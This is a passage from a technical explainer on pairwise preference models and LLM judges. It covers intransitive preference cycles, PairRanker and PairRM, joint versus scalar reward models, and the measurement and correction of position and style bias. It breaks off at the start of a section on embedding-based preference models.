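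The assumptions also describe real annotation poorly. InstructGPT's labellers ranked at most nine responses per prompt, and they agreed 72.6% of the time, well above the 50% expected from random rankings. If labellers split in the same proportion on every pair, this agreement rate would mean that about 84% of them preferred the same response. The theorem allows for unequal weights like these, but a cycle may need more responses to become likely as the weights become more unequal.

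Liu and colleagues also report a calculation that applies to whole populations. Three responses can be ranked in six ways. If every way of dividing a population among these six rankings is equally likely, about 6% of divisions produce a majority cycle. This figure is a better guide to how often disagreement alone could produce cycles, but there is no reason to expect every division to be equally likely in real populations.

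### What preference datasets can show

We might hope to get the rate from existing preference data. Most formats rule cycles out before anyone has labelled a single response:

| Labels collected for one prompt | Can they contain a cycle? |
|---|---|
| One verdict on one pair | No, because there are only two responses |
| A score for each of several responses | No, because numbers always have an order |
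| One labeller's ranking of several responses | No, because a ranking is an order |
| Rankings from three or more labellers | Yes, in the majority votes |
| Separate verdicts on every pair among three or more responses | Yes |

UltraFeedback can't show how often preferences are cyclic, even though it has four responses for each of its 63,967 prompts, as Tsai and colleagues describe. Its labels are scores from GPT-4, and scores on a single criterion can't form a cycle, so Zhang and colleagues had to switch criteria between pairs to get cycles. The rankings collected for InstructGPT have the same limitation, because a labeller whose preferences among three responses were cyclic had no way to record that.

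If a dataset has only one pair per prompt, the absence of cycles in it is no evidence that people's preferences are transitive. A preference model could still learn a cyclic rule, such as the one about accuracy and clarity, by combining pairs from different prompts, but no one could check from that data whether people choose in a cycle on any particular prompt.

### Measuring the rate

A direct measurement would start with a random sample of prompts from ordinary use and at least three responses to each. Many people would judge each pair of responses separately, with the order randomised. Some people should judge all three pairs of a triple, preferably on separate occasions. This would help distinguish cycles caused by disagreement between people from cycles caused by individuals applying different criteria to different pairs.

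A simple test for a suspected cycle requires each of its three majorities to be statistically significant. With 80 independent verdicts on a pair, at least 48 must favour the same response to reach the usual 5% level. If one of the three majorities does not exist in the population, the supposed cycle will pass the test less than 5% of the time.

Mild cycles are hard to detect with this test. If the true probabilities are all two thirds, it finds the cycle about 77% of the time using 240 verdicts, but if they are all 0.55, it finds the cycle about 1% of the time. Searching many triples for the most convincing cycle will also turn up false ones, so it is better to choose triples with one half of the data and test them with the other.

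*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) offers an alternative to separate tests. It uses the number of wins in each pair to estimate the probability that the preferences satisfy weak, moderate or strong stochastic transitivity. The moderate version requires $P(a \succ c)$ to be at least as large as the smaller of $P(a \succ b)$ and $P(b \succ c)$. The estimate can provide evidence for transitivity, whereas a non-significant test result may only mean that there were too few verdicts.

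Language-model judges are much cheaper to query, but repeating a question provides no new information if the judge always gives the same answer to the same input. Swapping the order of the responses and rewording the instructions are more useful checks for such a judge. If a cycle persists through both changes, it probably comes from how the judge compares those responses.

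## Reading both responses in one pass

Strict cycles seem to be rare, at least among language-model judges, so the ability to represent them is a weak reason to use a joint pairwise model. Jiang and colleagues built PairRanker because they expected a network to predict preferences more accurately if it could compare two responses directly. That could be true even where a scalar reward can represent the preferences perfectly.

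### How PairRanker scores a pair

PairRanker starts from DeBERTa-v3-large, a bidirectional encoder with about 400 million parameters. Its input is a single sequence containing the prompt, the first response and the second response, each preceded by a special marker token. The markers have no meaning of their own, but each has a vector, as every token does, and during training the network learns to gather useful information in that vector about the text that follows the marker.

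Attention lets the vector for each response's marker draw on the other response in every layer, so the network has no separate component for comparing them. After the last layer, the output head uses only the three marker vectors. It joins the prompt's vector to the first response's vector and passes the result through a small five-layer network, which returns a score $u_a$. The same small network scores the second response in the same way, giving $u_b$. The difference $u_a - u_b$ is PairRanker's confidence that $a$ is better. Jiang and colleagues also tried a head that left out the prompt's vector and one that averaged the vectors of many tokens, but the version above worked best.

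PairRanker's last step subtracts one response's score from the other's, as in a scalar reward model, but $u_a$ depends on $b$. If another response replaces $b$, the attention layers produce different vectors, and $a$ gets a different score. It might score 0.5 against $b$ and −0.5 against $c$. The score differences around three responses therefore don't have to sum to zero, so PairRanker can represent a cycle.

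### Training on five pairs per prompt

The training labels came from BARTScore, an automatic measure of how well a response matches a reference answer. In each pair, the response with the higher BARTScore was labeled as better. There were 11 responses to each prompt, and Jiang and colleagues added the reference answer to the pool, which makes 12 texts and 66 possible pairs. They sampled only five pairs per prompt, in random order, and found this was enough for decent results. Training took two days on a single graphics card.

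BARTScore gives each response a number, so the labels for any prompt contain no cycles, and a scalar reward could fit all of them. If PairRanker does better than a scalar model trained on the same labels, its ability to represent cycles can't be the reason.

The loss function that Jiang and colleagues print can't be the one they used. If the first response wins, the printed loss falls when either score rises, including the loser's. If the second response wins, the loss is zero whatever the scores are. A network could minimise it by giving every response an enormous score, and would learn nothing about which response is better. Their appendix names binary cross-entropy as the loss, and for a winner $w$ and a loser $l$ its standard form is

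$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(u_w) - \log\big(1 - \sigma(u_l)\big)$$

This raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, so the printed version is most likely a misprint.

If the standard form is right, applying the logistic function to $u_a - u_b$ keeps the responses in the right order but makes the model look more certain than it is. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(u_a)$ equals the probability that $a$ wins and $\sigma(u_b)$ equals the probability that $b$ wins. Then $u_a$ is the preference score, $u_b$ is minus the preference score, and their difference is twice the preference score. For example, if $a$ wins 73% of the time, the preference score is 1 and the difference is 2, so the logistic function gives 0.88 instead of 0.73.

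### The MixInstruct test

Jiang and colleagues created a dataset called MixInstruct to train and test PairRanker. It has 110,000 prompts, with responses from 11 open models such as Vicuna and Open Assistant. They kept 5,000 prompts for testing, had ChatGPT judge all 55 pairs of responses to each one, and ranked the responses by number of wins.

LLM-Blender compares PairRanker with two trained rankers that score one response at a time. SimCLS computes separate vectors for the prompt and the response and measures their similarity. SummaReranker reads the prompt and one response together, so it is more like a scalar reward model. The table combines results from the paper with figures from the model card for LLM-Blender's pair ranker, the version of PairRanker used in these experiments.

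| Method | Correlation with ChatGPT's ranking (Pearson, × 100) | Average rank of the chosen response | Chosen response ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.00 | 6.14 | 11.3% |
| Always Open Assistant | – | 3.90 | 17.4% |
| SimCLS | 39.89 | 3.50 | 26.7% |
| SummaReranker | 41.13 | 3.66 | 23.9% |
| PairRanker | 46.98 | 3.20 | 30.1% |

PairRanker's choices ranked 0.70 places better on average than Open Assistant, the single model with the best average rank. Most of that improvement doesn't require reading responses together. SimCLS, which doesn't read them together, improves on Open Assistant by 0.40 places by choosing a model for each prompt, and PairRanker adds another 0.30.

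PairRanker also agreed with ChatGPT's ranking more closely than BARTScore did, although PairRanker was trained on BARTScore's scores. BARTScore's correlation with ChatGPT's ranking was 38.49, even though BARTScore uses the reference answer and PairRanker doesn't. SimCLS and SummaReranker also beat BARTScore, by smaller margins. A plausible explanation is that BARTScore is noisy on any one prompt, and a network trained on 100,000 prompts averages out some of that noise as it learns the general pattern.

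PairRanker did worse on one measure. Its choices were at least as good as Vicuna's responses on 54.8% of prompts, compared with 55.6% for SummaReranker and 62.8% for Open Assistant. Average rank is probably the better summary because it uses all 11 models, but PairRanker's lead is less consistent than the correlations suggest.

It is hard to tell how much of PairRanker's lead comes from joint reading. PairRanker and SummaReranker also differ in their output heads and in how they learn from the labels, and Jiang and colleagues name the pretrained network that PairRanker uses but not the ones its rivals use. PairRanker also used far more computation. It reads every pair in both orders, so each response takes part in 20 passes, compared with one in SummaReranker. Adding up the results of those 20 passes averages out random errors.

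Other experiments in the same paper suggest that this averaging is a minor factor. Jiang and colleagues tested a shorter procedure that compares each response only with the best one found so far. On Chinese-to-English translation, the full set of comparisons improved the standard BLEU score by 6.1% over the translation model's default output, compared with 5.5% for the shorter procedure and 0.6% for SummaReranker. On news summaries, the corresponding gains in ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference, were 6.4%, 6.1% and 5.8%.

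The choice of judge is a bigger problem. ChatGPT wrote the reference answers for 72% of MixInstruct's prompts, and GPT-4 wrote another 21%. PairRanker was trained to rank responses higher when they resemble those references, and ChatGPT then judged its choices. Jiang and colleagues say they also showed ChatGPT the reference answers, although their published judging prompt has no place for them. The test may therefore partly measure how well a ranker picks out answers that sound like ChatGPT. SimCLS and SummaReranker could benefit from this too, so it doesn't account for PairRanker's lead, but the test doesn't establish how well PairRanker predicts what people prefer.

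### PairRM

In November 2023, LLM-Blender (2023), the project behind PairRanker, released a version called PairRM that was meant for general use. It has the same DeBERTa network with 0.4 billion parameters, but its training data are preference comparisons instead of BARTScore labels. The original model card from LLM-Blender lists six datasets:

- OpenAI's comparisons of summaries
- OpenAI's comparisons of WebGPT answers
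- Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons
- conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous chatbots
- UltraFeedback
- a synthetic set of instruction pairs

GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's scores, and the last dataset has "synthetic" in its name, so LLM-Blender's description of all six datasets as human preference data is inaccurate.

LLM-Blender reports PairRM's agreement with the preferred answers on three tests. Auto-J's test covers tasks such as summarising, coding and creative writing. The HHH-alignment test checks for helpful, honest and harmless answers, and the MT-Bench data contain people's choices between chatbot responses.

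| Model | Parameters | Auto-J | HHH-alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | 0.4 billion | 59.1% | 84.6% | 59.0% |
| UltraRM | 13 billion | 59.9% | 83.7% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 61.9% | 88.7% | 63.9% |

Random guessing scores only 34.3% on MT-Bench, which suggests that ties count as a third possible answer, so 59% is further above chance than it would be with two. PairRM roughly matches UltraRM, a scalar reward model, at a thirtieth of the size. Its lead on HHH-alignment is only two of 221 comparisons, as the percentages correspond to 187 correct answers for PairRM and 185 for UltraRM.

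LLM-Blender attributes these results to both joint reading and the training data, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Data alone can make up for a difference in size. The card for *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, a small personal project on Hugging Face, reports that a model with 184 million parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, got 70.3% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs right, while an older reward model with 435 million parameters and different training data got 60.1%. PairRM had a similar advantage on MT-Bench, because LMSYS collected both the MT-Bench judgments and the Chatbot Arena conversations in PairRM's training set.

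PairRM's main practical limit is the length of its input. The original PairRanker cut the prompt and each response at 128 tokens. PairRM allows 1,224 tokens for the prompt and 412 for each response, or 2,048 in total. In LLM-Blender's published code for the standard Hugging Face library, any space the prompt doesn't need goes to the responses, so a prompt of 48 tokens leaves 1,000 for each. If a text is too long, the code cuts off the end. A long solution to a maths problem can lose its final answer this way, and a long conversation can lose the user's latest question. The developer of Better-PairRM, a retrained version on Hugging Face, warned that cutting prompts from the right could cause serious problems.

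The same code returns one number per pair, and the sign shows which response PairRM prefers. In LLM-Blender's example, the prompt is "I love you!" and PairRM compares "I hate you!" with "I love you, too!". It returns −1.25, which favours the second response. Read as a preference score, this would give the first response a 22% chance of being better. However, LLM-Blender explains only what the sign means, so it would be unwise to treat the number as a calibrated score without checking it against real choices.

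### Verdicts from a next-token predictor

A joint model can use the language model's existing output head, which gives every possible next token a logit, a number that is higher for more probable tokens. Munos and colleagues did this for their preference model. Their prompt contains a text and two summaries and asks whether summary "1" or "2" is better. They take the logit $\ell$ of a single fixed token and use $\sigma(\ell)$ as the probability that the first summary is preferred.

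Before fine-tuning, $\ell$ means very little, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged. Training on human comparisons turns it into a preference score. Munos and colleagues used T5 models, which read the input with a bidirectional encoder and produce the output with a decoder.

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, built a pair preference model from Llama 3, a purely causal language model, in the version with 8 billion parameters. The input contains the conversation, a response labelled A and a response labelled B, and the model learns to produce the letter of the better one. The preference probability uses only the probabilities of those two letters:

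$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B} = \sigma(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

The preference score is the difference between two logits, so adding a constant to both doesn't change it. Fine-tuning is ordinary next-token prediction with a one-token answer, which makes this design easy to build from any chat model.

Causal attention restricts how the network can compare the responses. If response B contains a fact that casts doubt on response A, the network can make the connection only while it processes B or at the final position, where it outputs the letter. A larger pretrained model may more than make up for this because it has learned far more than a 0.4-billion-parameter encoder, but the two responses still have unequal roles in the computation.

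Generative judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They are still joint pairwise models, because both responses are in the input. *PairJudge RM* (2025), for example, has 7.6 billion parameters and was fine-tuned from a Qwen model to compare two solutions to a maths problem step by step. The written reasoning comes after both solutions, so the model can draw on either of them throughout, which eases the restriction of causal attention.

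The reasoning makes a preference probability harder to get. The same judge can write different reasoning $c$ each time and reach different verdicts, so the probability is an average over everything it might write:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\,P(a \succ b \mid x, c)\,\big]$$

Estimating the preference probability of a judge that reasons first takes several samples, each perhaps hundreds of tokens long, whereas the designs of Munos, Dong and their colleagues need one pass. Sampling a single verdict takes less compute but gives much less information about how close the comparison is. Reasoning also doesn't guarantee more coherent preferences, since Xu and colleagues found that it produced extra cycles with GPT-4-Turbo.

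### Does joint reading reveal small differences?

A model can catch some small differences between responses even when it scores each one alone, though Jiang and colleagues argue that it may miss them. The documentation for Hugging Face's *PEAR*, a pairwise metric for machine translation, gives two Spanish translations of "The cat is on the mat." One puts the cat on a rug (*alfombra*) and the other on a map (*mapa*). The sentences differ only in the last noun and its article, but a scorer that knows Spanish can tell from the source sentence that the map is wrong, without seeing the other translation.

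Joint reading should help more when an error is hard to notice in isolation. Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 24, and one response answers 408 while the other answers 398. A scalar model has to check each whole calculation without knowing where a mistake might be. Because the answers differ, at least one must be wrong, and a joint model can start checking at the first step where the calculations differ. The second response can therefore help the model judge the first, even if it isn't reliable.

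This argument applies to networks with limited ability. A perfect scalar model would already score 408 as correct, and if preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly, nothing in one response can change the correct reward for the other. A joint model can then be at a disadvantage. A scalar model compares responses by subtracting their rewards, so its preferences are always consistent across pairs, but a joint model has to learn that consistency from data and may learn it badly from few training pairs.

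Scalar models also may not be bad at close comparisons. When two responses are nearly identical, a scalar model tends to make nearly the same errors on both, and subtracting the two scores removes the shared errors.

Jiang and colleagues have some evidence for their claim. In further tests, one model produced 30 candidates for each input, which are likely to be much more alike than responses from 11 different models. PairRanker's advantage over SummaReranker was small on news summaries, where the reference texts average 70 words. It was larger on translation, where they average 31 words, and on writing a sentence from given concepts, where they average 13. On that last task, SummaReranker's choices scored 1.2% lower than the model's default output, while PairRanker's scored 2.5% higher. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shorter texts are more alike and so benefit more from direct comparison.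 But the three tasks differ in more than length, and SummaReranker was originally designed to rank summaries, so it may be better suited to that task.

PairRanker was less accurate on pairs that were closer in quality, so close pairs are hard for joint models too. For the claim to hold, joint reading must lose less accuracy on these pairs than separate scoring does. A good way to test this would be to train a scalar model and a joint model from the same network on the same pairs, then compare the accuracy gap between them on close and distant pairs.

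Dong and colleagues come closer to this, since they also trained a scalar reward model from Llama 3. On RewardBench, the pair model scored several points higher than the scalar model on reasoning problems (maths and code) and about the same elsewhere. That fits the multiplication example, since a single wrong step in these problems can decide which response is better, and a second solution helps to find it.

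A flaw in the maths part of RewardBench weakens this evidence. Each example pairs a correct solution written by a person with a faulty one written by a language model. The two differ in style as well as correctness, and a joint model can detect the difference in style as easily as the wrong step.

### Superficial contrasts

A joint model's sensitivity to small differences can extend to irrelevant ones. If two responses are equally accurate, they may differ only in length, formatting or tone, and a model that has to choose between them will base its choice on those differences.

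Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this with prompted language-model judges in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They edited responses to add features that judges tend to favour but that don't improve quality, such as a more assertive tone. The edits flipped about 35% of preferences when the judge compared two responses together, compared with 9% when it scored each response separately. The judging format may explain part of this gap, since a small bias can flip a forced choice between close responses but leave a score on a short scale unchanged. The judges were also general-purpose models, and a model trained on human comparisons could behave differently.

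Scalar reward models also have superficial biases, the best known being a preference for longer responses, but their biases are easier to measure. Suppose adding a paragraph of filler to a response raises its scalar reward by 0.5. Its preference score then rises by 0.5 against every rival. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 62% against a response with the same original reward, and from 88% to 92% against one whose reward was 2 points lower. A developer can estimate the 0.5 once and correct for it.

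In a joint model, the effect of filler in one response can depend on the other response. The filler might make no difference when the other response contains an obvious error, but decide the verdict when both are correct. A bias test built from easy pairs could therefore miss severe bias on close ones. Joint reading is also supposed to help most on close pairs, so a test of a joint model should include many of them, with style edits that leave the content unchanged.

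## Order symmetry and position bias

A joint pairwise model reads one response before the other, and swapping them can change its verdict even though their order has nothing to do with their quality. Position bias is a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. A model has order symmetry if its probabilities for $a \succ b$ and $b \succ a$ sum to one whichever response comes first. Scalar reward models have order symmetry automatically because they read one response at a time.

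### Why joint models are not symmetric

PairRanker is almost symmetric. It scores both responses with the same small network and subtracts one score from the other, so if the attention layers treated the two responses alike, swapping them would only flip the sign of the difference. But the attention layers use each token's position, so the vector for $a$'s marker, and therefore the score $u_a$, depends on whether $a$ comes before or after $b$.

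Causal attention adds a second asymmetry, because only the second response's tokens can attend to the other response. Models that answer with a letter can also be biased because the underlying language model may assign "A" a higher probability than "B" regardless of what the responses contain.

The usual training loss doesn't correct any of this, since it never compares the two orders of the same pair. It can even create a bias. If the winner comes first in 60% of the training pairs, a network can lower its loss by adding $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.4, to the score of every first response.

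### Splitting a score into preference and bias

Let $f(a,b)$ be the model's score for the first response, in log-odds, when $a$ comes first and $b$ second. With scores for both orders, we can write $f(a,b) = s(a,b) + \beta(a,b)$, where

$$s(a,b) = \frac{f(a,b) - f(b,a)}{2}, \qquad \beta(a,b) = \frac{f(a,b) + f(b,a)}{2}$$

Swapping the responses changes the sign of $s$ and leaves $\beta$ unchanged. So $s$ behaves like a preference score, and $\beta$ is the position bias for this pair.

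Suppose the model returns 1.2 when $a$ comes first and 0.4 when $b$ comes first. Both scores are positive, so the first response wins both times and the two verdicts contradict each other. The bias is $(1.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.8$. The corrected score for $a$ is $(1.2 - 0.4)/2 = 0.4$, which still favours $a$ and gives a probability of 0.60 that $a$ is preferred.

The verdict depends on the order of the responses whenever the bias is larger in absolute value than the corrected score. With a bias of 0.8, swapping the responses changes the verdict on any pair whose corrected probability is between 0.31 and 0.69. Position bias therefore changes verdicts mostly on close pairs, where joint reading is supposed to help most.

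### Averaging scores or averaging probabilities

The corrected score is the average of the log-odds from the two orders. Many developers average the probabilities instead. In the example, the model gives $a$ a probability of 0.769 when $a$ comes first and 0.401 when it comes second. These average to 0.585, slightly less than the 0.60 obtained by averaging log-odds.

Both methods always pick the same winner. The average probability of $a$ exceeds one half exactly when $\sigma(s+\beta) > \sigma(\beta - s)$, which holds exactly when $s$ is positive. They differ only in how confident the result is. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, work out the size of the difference for close pairs. Averaging probabilities multiplies the preference score by about

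$$1 - D^2, \qquad D = \tanh(\beta/2)$$

where $D$ is the probability of picking the first of two equally good responses minus the probability of picking the second. A bias of 0.8 gives a $D$ of 0.38 and a factor of 0.86. The score of 0.4 shrinks to 0.34, and $\sigma(0.34)$ is the 0.585 above.

If position bias simply adds to the log-odds, averaging the log-odds from the two orders is the right correction. But this gives a lot of weight to an overconfident judgment. Suppose a model gives $a$ a probability of 0.998 when $a$ comes first and 0.27 when it comes second. Averaging the log-odds gives a probability of about 0.93, whereas averaging the probabilities gives 0.63, which seems more sensible when the two judgments disagree so much.

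*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses this shrinkage. It prompts general language models to compare two responses in both orders, averages the probabilities, and discards verdicts whose average is too close to one half. It sets the cutoff on labelled comparisons so that the expected error rate among the remaining verdicts stays below a chosen level. The paper also tests measuring confidence by whether the two verdicts agree. Both methods were equally accurate, but the averaged probabilities were better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones in every test. A verdict alone doesn't show how certain the model was.

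### Measuring position bias

When we know which response in each pair is better, a model can do one of four things across the two orders. Let $R$ be the share of pairs it gets right both times, $W$ the share it gets wrong both times, $F$ the share where it picks the first response both times, and $L$ the share where it picks the second both times. Three measures are in common use:

- The flip rate is $F + L$, the share of pairs where the verdict changes with the order.
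- The accuracy gap is $F - L$, the accuracy when the better response comes first minus the accuracy when it comes second.
- Both-orders accuracy is $R$, which counts only pairs the model gets right both times. It equals the average accuracy over the two orders minus half the flip rate.

The accuracy gap can be zero even when the flip rate is high, because flips towards the first response cancel flips towards the second. The flip rate can overstate position bias, because many generative judges sample their output at random and a verdict can change between two runs by chance. Running the same order twice shows how much of the flip rate is due to chance.

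Both-orders accuracy is strict and easy to misread. A judge that guesses independently each time is right 50% of the time in each order but only 25% of the time in both. The measure also counts every flip as a failure, even for pairs like the one in the worked example, where averaging the scores would identify the better response.

A model can be consistent by all of these measures and still judge poorly. For example, a judge that always picks the longer response has a flip rate and an accuracy gap of zero, but it is wrong whenever the shorter response is better. Correcting for order removes $\beta$ but does not fix any errors in $s$.

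### Recent measurements

In *FormalRewardBench*, Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between a correct and an incorrect proof of the same theorem. The 250 pairs are written in Lean 4, a formal language in which software can check proofs. They tested general models with a judging prompt, generative judges trained on preference data, and models trained to write proofs. The flip rates in this table are 100% minus the published agreement rates.

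| Model | Type | Correct proof first | Correct proof second | Right in both orders | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | prompted | 85.0% | 69.7% | 59.8% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | prompted | 48.3% | 44.4% | 25.2% | 42.3% |
| Selene-1-70B | trained judge | 50.0% | 60.4% | 44.4% | 21.6% |
| RISE-Judge-7B | trained judge | 33.2% | 58.4% | 32.0% | 27.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | proof writer | 94.9% | 9.8% | 9.4% | 85.9% |
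| Independent guessing | – | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B picks the first proof almost regardless of what it contains. RISE-Judge-7B was trained on preference data and still leans towards the second, so such training doesn't reliably remove the bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a gap of only 4 points but flips on 42% of pairs, and its results look much like guessing. Ulusan and colleagues sampled the verdicts at random, so some of every model's flips are probably due to chance.

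Ulusan and colleagues conclude that most models perform at or below the random baseline. For both-orders accuracy, that is true only if the baseline is 50%. Independent guesses would be right in both orders 25% of the time, and 17 of the 26 models score above that.

They also report lower scores for pairwise judging than for scoring each proof separately, but a pairwise judgment counts as correct only if the verdict is right in both orders. Claude Opus 4.5 got 70.1% with separate scores and 59.8% with pairwise judging. Its pairwise average over the two orders is 77%, higher than with separate scores. This comparison still isn't entirely fair, because separate scoring gets no credit for a tie.

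Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the most extreme case in the same test. Its verdicts matched across the two orders on 98.4% of pairs, but it was right in both orders on none of them. Ulusan and colleagues interpret this as consistently choosing the wrong proof. However, choosing the wrong proof on 98.4% of pairs would require telling correct proofs from incorrect ones almost perfectly, which seems unlikely for a weak judge. The model may instead have rarely given a usable verdict, with the scoring treating this as an error. Under either explanation, the agreement rate alone would give a misleadingly good impression of the model's accuracy.

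Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report an even larger accuracy gap for a trained judge in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They tested generative judges with the responses in the dataset's original order, with every pair reversed, and with a random mix of the two. On PPE-IFEval, a test of following instructions, RRM-7B scored 29.6% in one fixed order and 75.8% in the other, so its verdict must have changed on at least 46% of pairs. The random mix gave 51.0%, which is about what random guessing would score and hides the strong dependence on order.

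| Trained generative judge | PPE-IFEval, two fixed orders | Average spread over six tests |
|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6% and 75.8% | 22.1 points |
| RM-R1-7B (from DeepSeek) | 52.8% and 54.7% | 6.2 points |
| RM-R1-7B (from Qwen) | 54.8% and 50.4% | 4.6 points |
| Rubric-RM | 70.8% and 67.2% | 2.5 points |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.8% and 71.0% | 1.3 points |

The spread is the highest accuracy minus the lowest among the three arrangements. The smaller values may be mostly noise. On one test, the RM-R1 model built from DeepSeek scored 79.0% and 70.6% in the two fixed orders but 69.7% on the random mix, which should have been near the middle. A model can also have a small spread and a high flip rate, as Gemini 2.5 Flash does.

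Position bias also affects models that judge images and videos. *Think Before You Score* (2026) reports that judges, especially smaller models, are substantially inconsistent when they compare generated images in both orders. In *AesRM*, Han, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that a model they trained to compare videos has less position bias than existing ones.

All the language judges above are generative, so their figures are weak evidence about a small trained ranker such as PairRM. Its encoder has no causal mask and doesn't choose between letter labels, although it does use position information. The bias is easy to measure by running a sample of pairs in both orders. With 400 pairs and a flip rate of 20%, the estimate has a standard error of 2 percentage points.

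### How bias distorts a judge's sensitivity

Some leaderboards combine verdicts from several judges and give more weight to judges with high sensitivity, which means that their preferences respond strongly to differences in quality. In the *OSCAR* model, the probability that a judge picks the first response is

$$\sigma\big(\gamma\,(q_{\text{first}} - q_{\text{second}}) + \beta\big)$$

where $q$ is the quality of the language model that wrote each response, $\gamma$ is the judge's sensitivity and $\beta$ is its position bias. *OSCAR* also includes terms for length and for judges that favour their own model family.

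Leaving out $\beta$ makes the estimate of $\gamma$ too low, even when every pair appears in both orders, because of the same shrinkage that turned 0.60 into 0.585. A judge that picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time has a $D$ of 0.8, so its estimated sensitivity falls to about 36% of the true value when quality differences are small. Such a judge may be good at telling strong responses from weak ones and still get a low estimate.

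Liu and colleagues reanalysed 65,208 verdicts from generative judges on four datasets. On one dataset, also estimating $\beta$ raised the sensitivity of Llama-4-Scout from 0.36 to 0.67. Averaging its verdicts over the two orders helped little, leaving its sensitivity at 54% of the adjusted value, although the median judge kept 93% of its adjusted sensitivity.

Across 15 judges, the ratio of unadjusted to adjusted sensitivity had a correlation of 0.99 with the predicted $1 - D^2$, on a log scale. This is limited evidence for the adjusted model, because when the orders are balanced and the quality differences are small, the two fits mathematically differ by about this factor whether or not the adjusted model describes the judge correctly. Tests on verdicts that the model had not seen are more informative. In these tests, including position reduced the average log loss, the same loss used to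 train reward models, by 14% to 23%.

The adjustment also changed the leaderboard rankings. On MT-Bench, the unadjusted model ranked claude-v1 first, while the adjusted one ranked GPT-4 first and reproduced the full order of six models from human votes. But the adjustment can't correct a judge so biased that its verdicts contain almost no information about quality. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first response in more than 99% of verdicts when it saw the same pairs in both orders. Its adjusted sensitivity in the 15-judge experiment would have been zero, so Liu and colleagues left it out.

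### Remedies

The main remedies differ in when the extra computation takes place and in how much of the bias they remove.

| Remedy | Extra cost | Effect on position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the order in training | almost none | removes the incentive for it |
| Subtract the average bias | both orders on a calibration sample | removes the part common to all pairs |
| Penalise inconsistency in training | a second pass per training pair | reduces it on pairs like the training data |
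| Score both orders in use | a second pass per comparison | cancels it for every pair |
| Build symmetry into the model | depends on the design | cancels it for every pair |

Shuffling makes position useless for predicting the label, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a symmetric model has the lowest loss. Real training only approximates this. Xu and colleagues attribute Rubric-ARM's small spread to shuffling, but they didn't train a version without it. Rubric-ARM also writes a list of criteria before judging, and so does Rubric-RM, which has the second smallest spread.

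A stricter version filters the training data. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write example judgments for a generative judge of creative writing. Claude gave the first response the higher score about 60% of the time, although the better response came first in exactly half the examples. Jia and colleagues kept a pair only if Claude judged it correctly in both orders, which left 500 of 1,000 pairs. This filter keeps order-dependent verdicts out of the examples, but it probably also removes many of the close pairs that a judge most needs to learn from.

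They then added a correction during reinforcement learning. If 60% of the verdicts in a training batch favour the first response, correct verdicts for the first response get a weight of 0.8 and correct verdicts for the second get 1.2. The correction needs no extra passes, but it responds only to the overall balance of a batch, so it doesn't correct a judge that favours the first position on some pairs and the second position equally often on others.

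A consistency penalty acts on each pair separately. For a model that returns a score, the developer can add a multiple of

$$\big(f(a,b) + f(b,a)\big)^2 = 4\beta(a,b)^2$$

to the loss. In the worked example, this is $1.6^2$, or 2.56. The penalty has to accompany the ordinary loss, because a model that returns zero for every pair would satisfy it perfectly. The equivalent for a generative judge is to reward it only when it is right in both orders. After training, either kind of model needs only one pass per comparison, but nothing guarantees symmetry on new pairs.

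Subtracting an average bias needs no retraining. If a model's average bias is 0.8, the developer can subtract 0.8 from every score. This gives exactly the right answer in the worked example, but on a pair with a bias of 0.1, it would leave an error of 0.7 in the opposite direction.

Scoring both orders removes position bias without assuming anything about how the bias varies, but it doubles the number of model calls. *GRAM* (2025), which describes a generative reward model, adds the swapped input to remove this bias. When a judge samples its reasoning, each pass also varies randomly, so two passes give symmetry only on average.

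When a judge returns only verdicts, the developer has to decide how to handle flips. Xu and colleagues use two rules when training language models with Rubric-ARM. In reinforcement learning, a response earns half a point for each order in which it wins, so a flip gives each response 0.5. For DPO, they discard pairs whose verdict flips. At Claude Opus 4.5's flip rate on formal proofs, this rule would discard about a third of the data. In the worked example, both rules lose the small preference for $a$ in the scores.

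*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes a model with symmetry built in. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* uses a network that reads both responses and returns a number $S$, and takes the preference score to be

$$S(a,b) - S(b,a)$$

Swapping the responses always flips the sign, whatever the network has learned. The paper reports that this method agrees with human preferences more often than scoring each response directly. It takes two passes, like averaging, but the subtraction is also part of the training loss. Any bias in $S$ cancels before the loss is computed, so training doesn't reduce it. A developer who later drops the second pass to save money could find that $S$ alone has a severe position bias.

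A joint model could in principle be symmetric in a single pass. Both responses would need the same position numbers and the same marker, attention would have to work equally in both directions, and a separate code would indicate only whether two tokens belong to the same response. Subtracting the two scores at the end, as PairRanker does, would then give exact order symmetry. However, a pretrained network was trained with ordinary position numbers and would need to adapt. Embedding models avoid the problem because they process each response separately and can compare the two vectors with a skew-symmetric rule, which changes sign when the vectors are swapped.

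## Comparing responses through embeddings

The General Preference Model (GPM) of Zhang and colleagues is an embedding model whose comparison rule can represent cycles.

### The preference score

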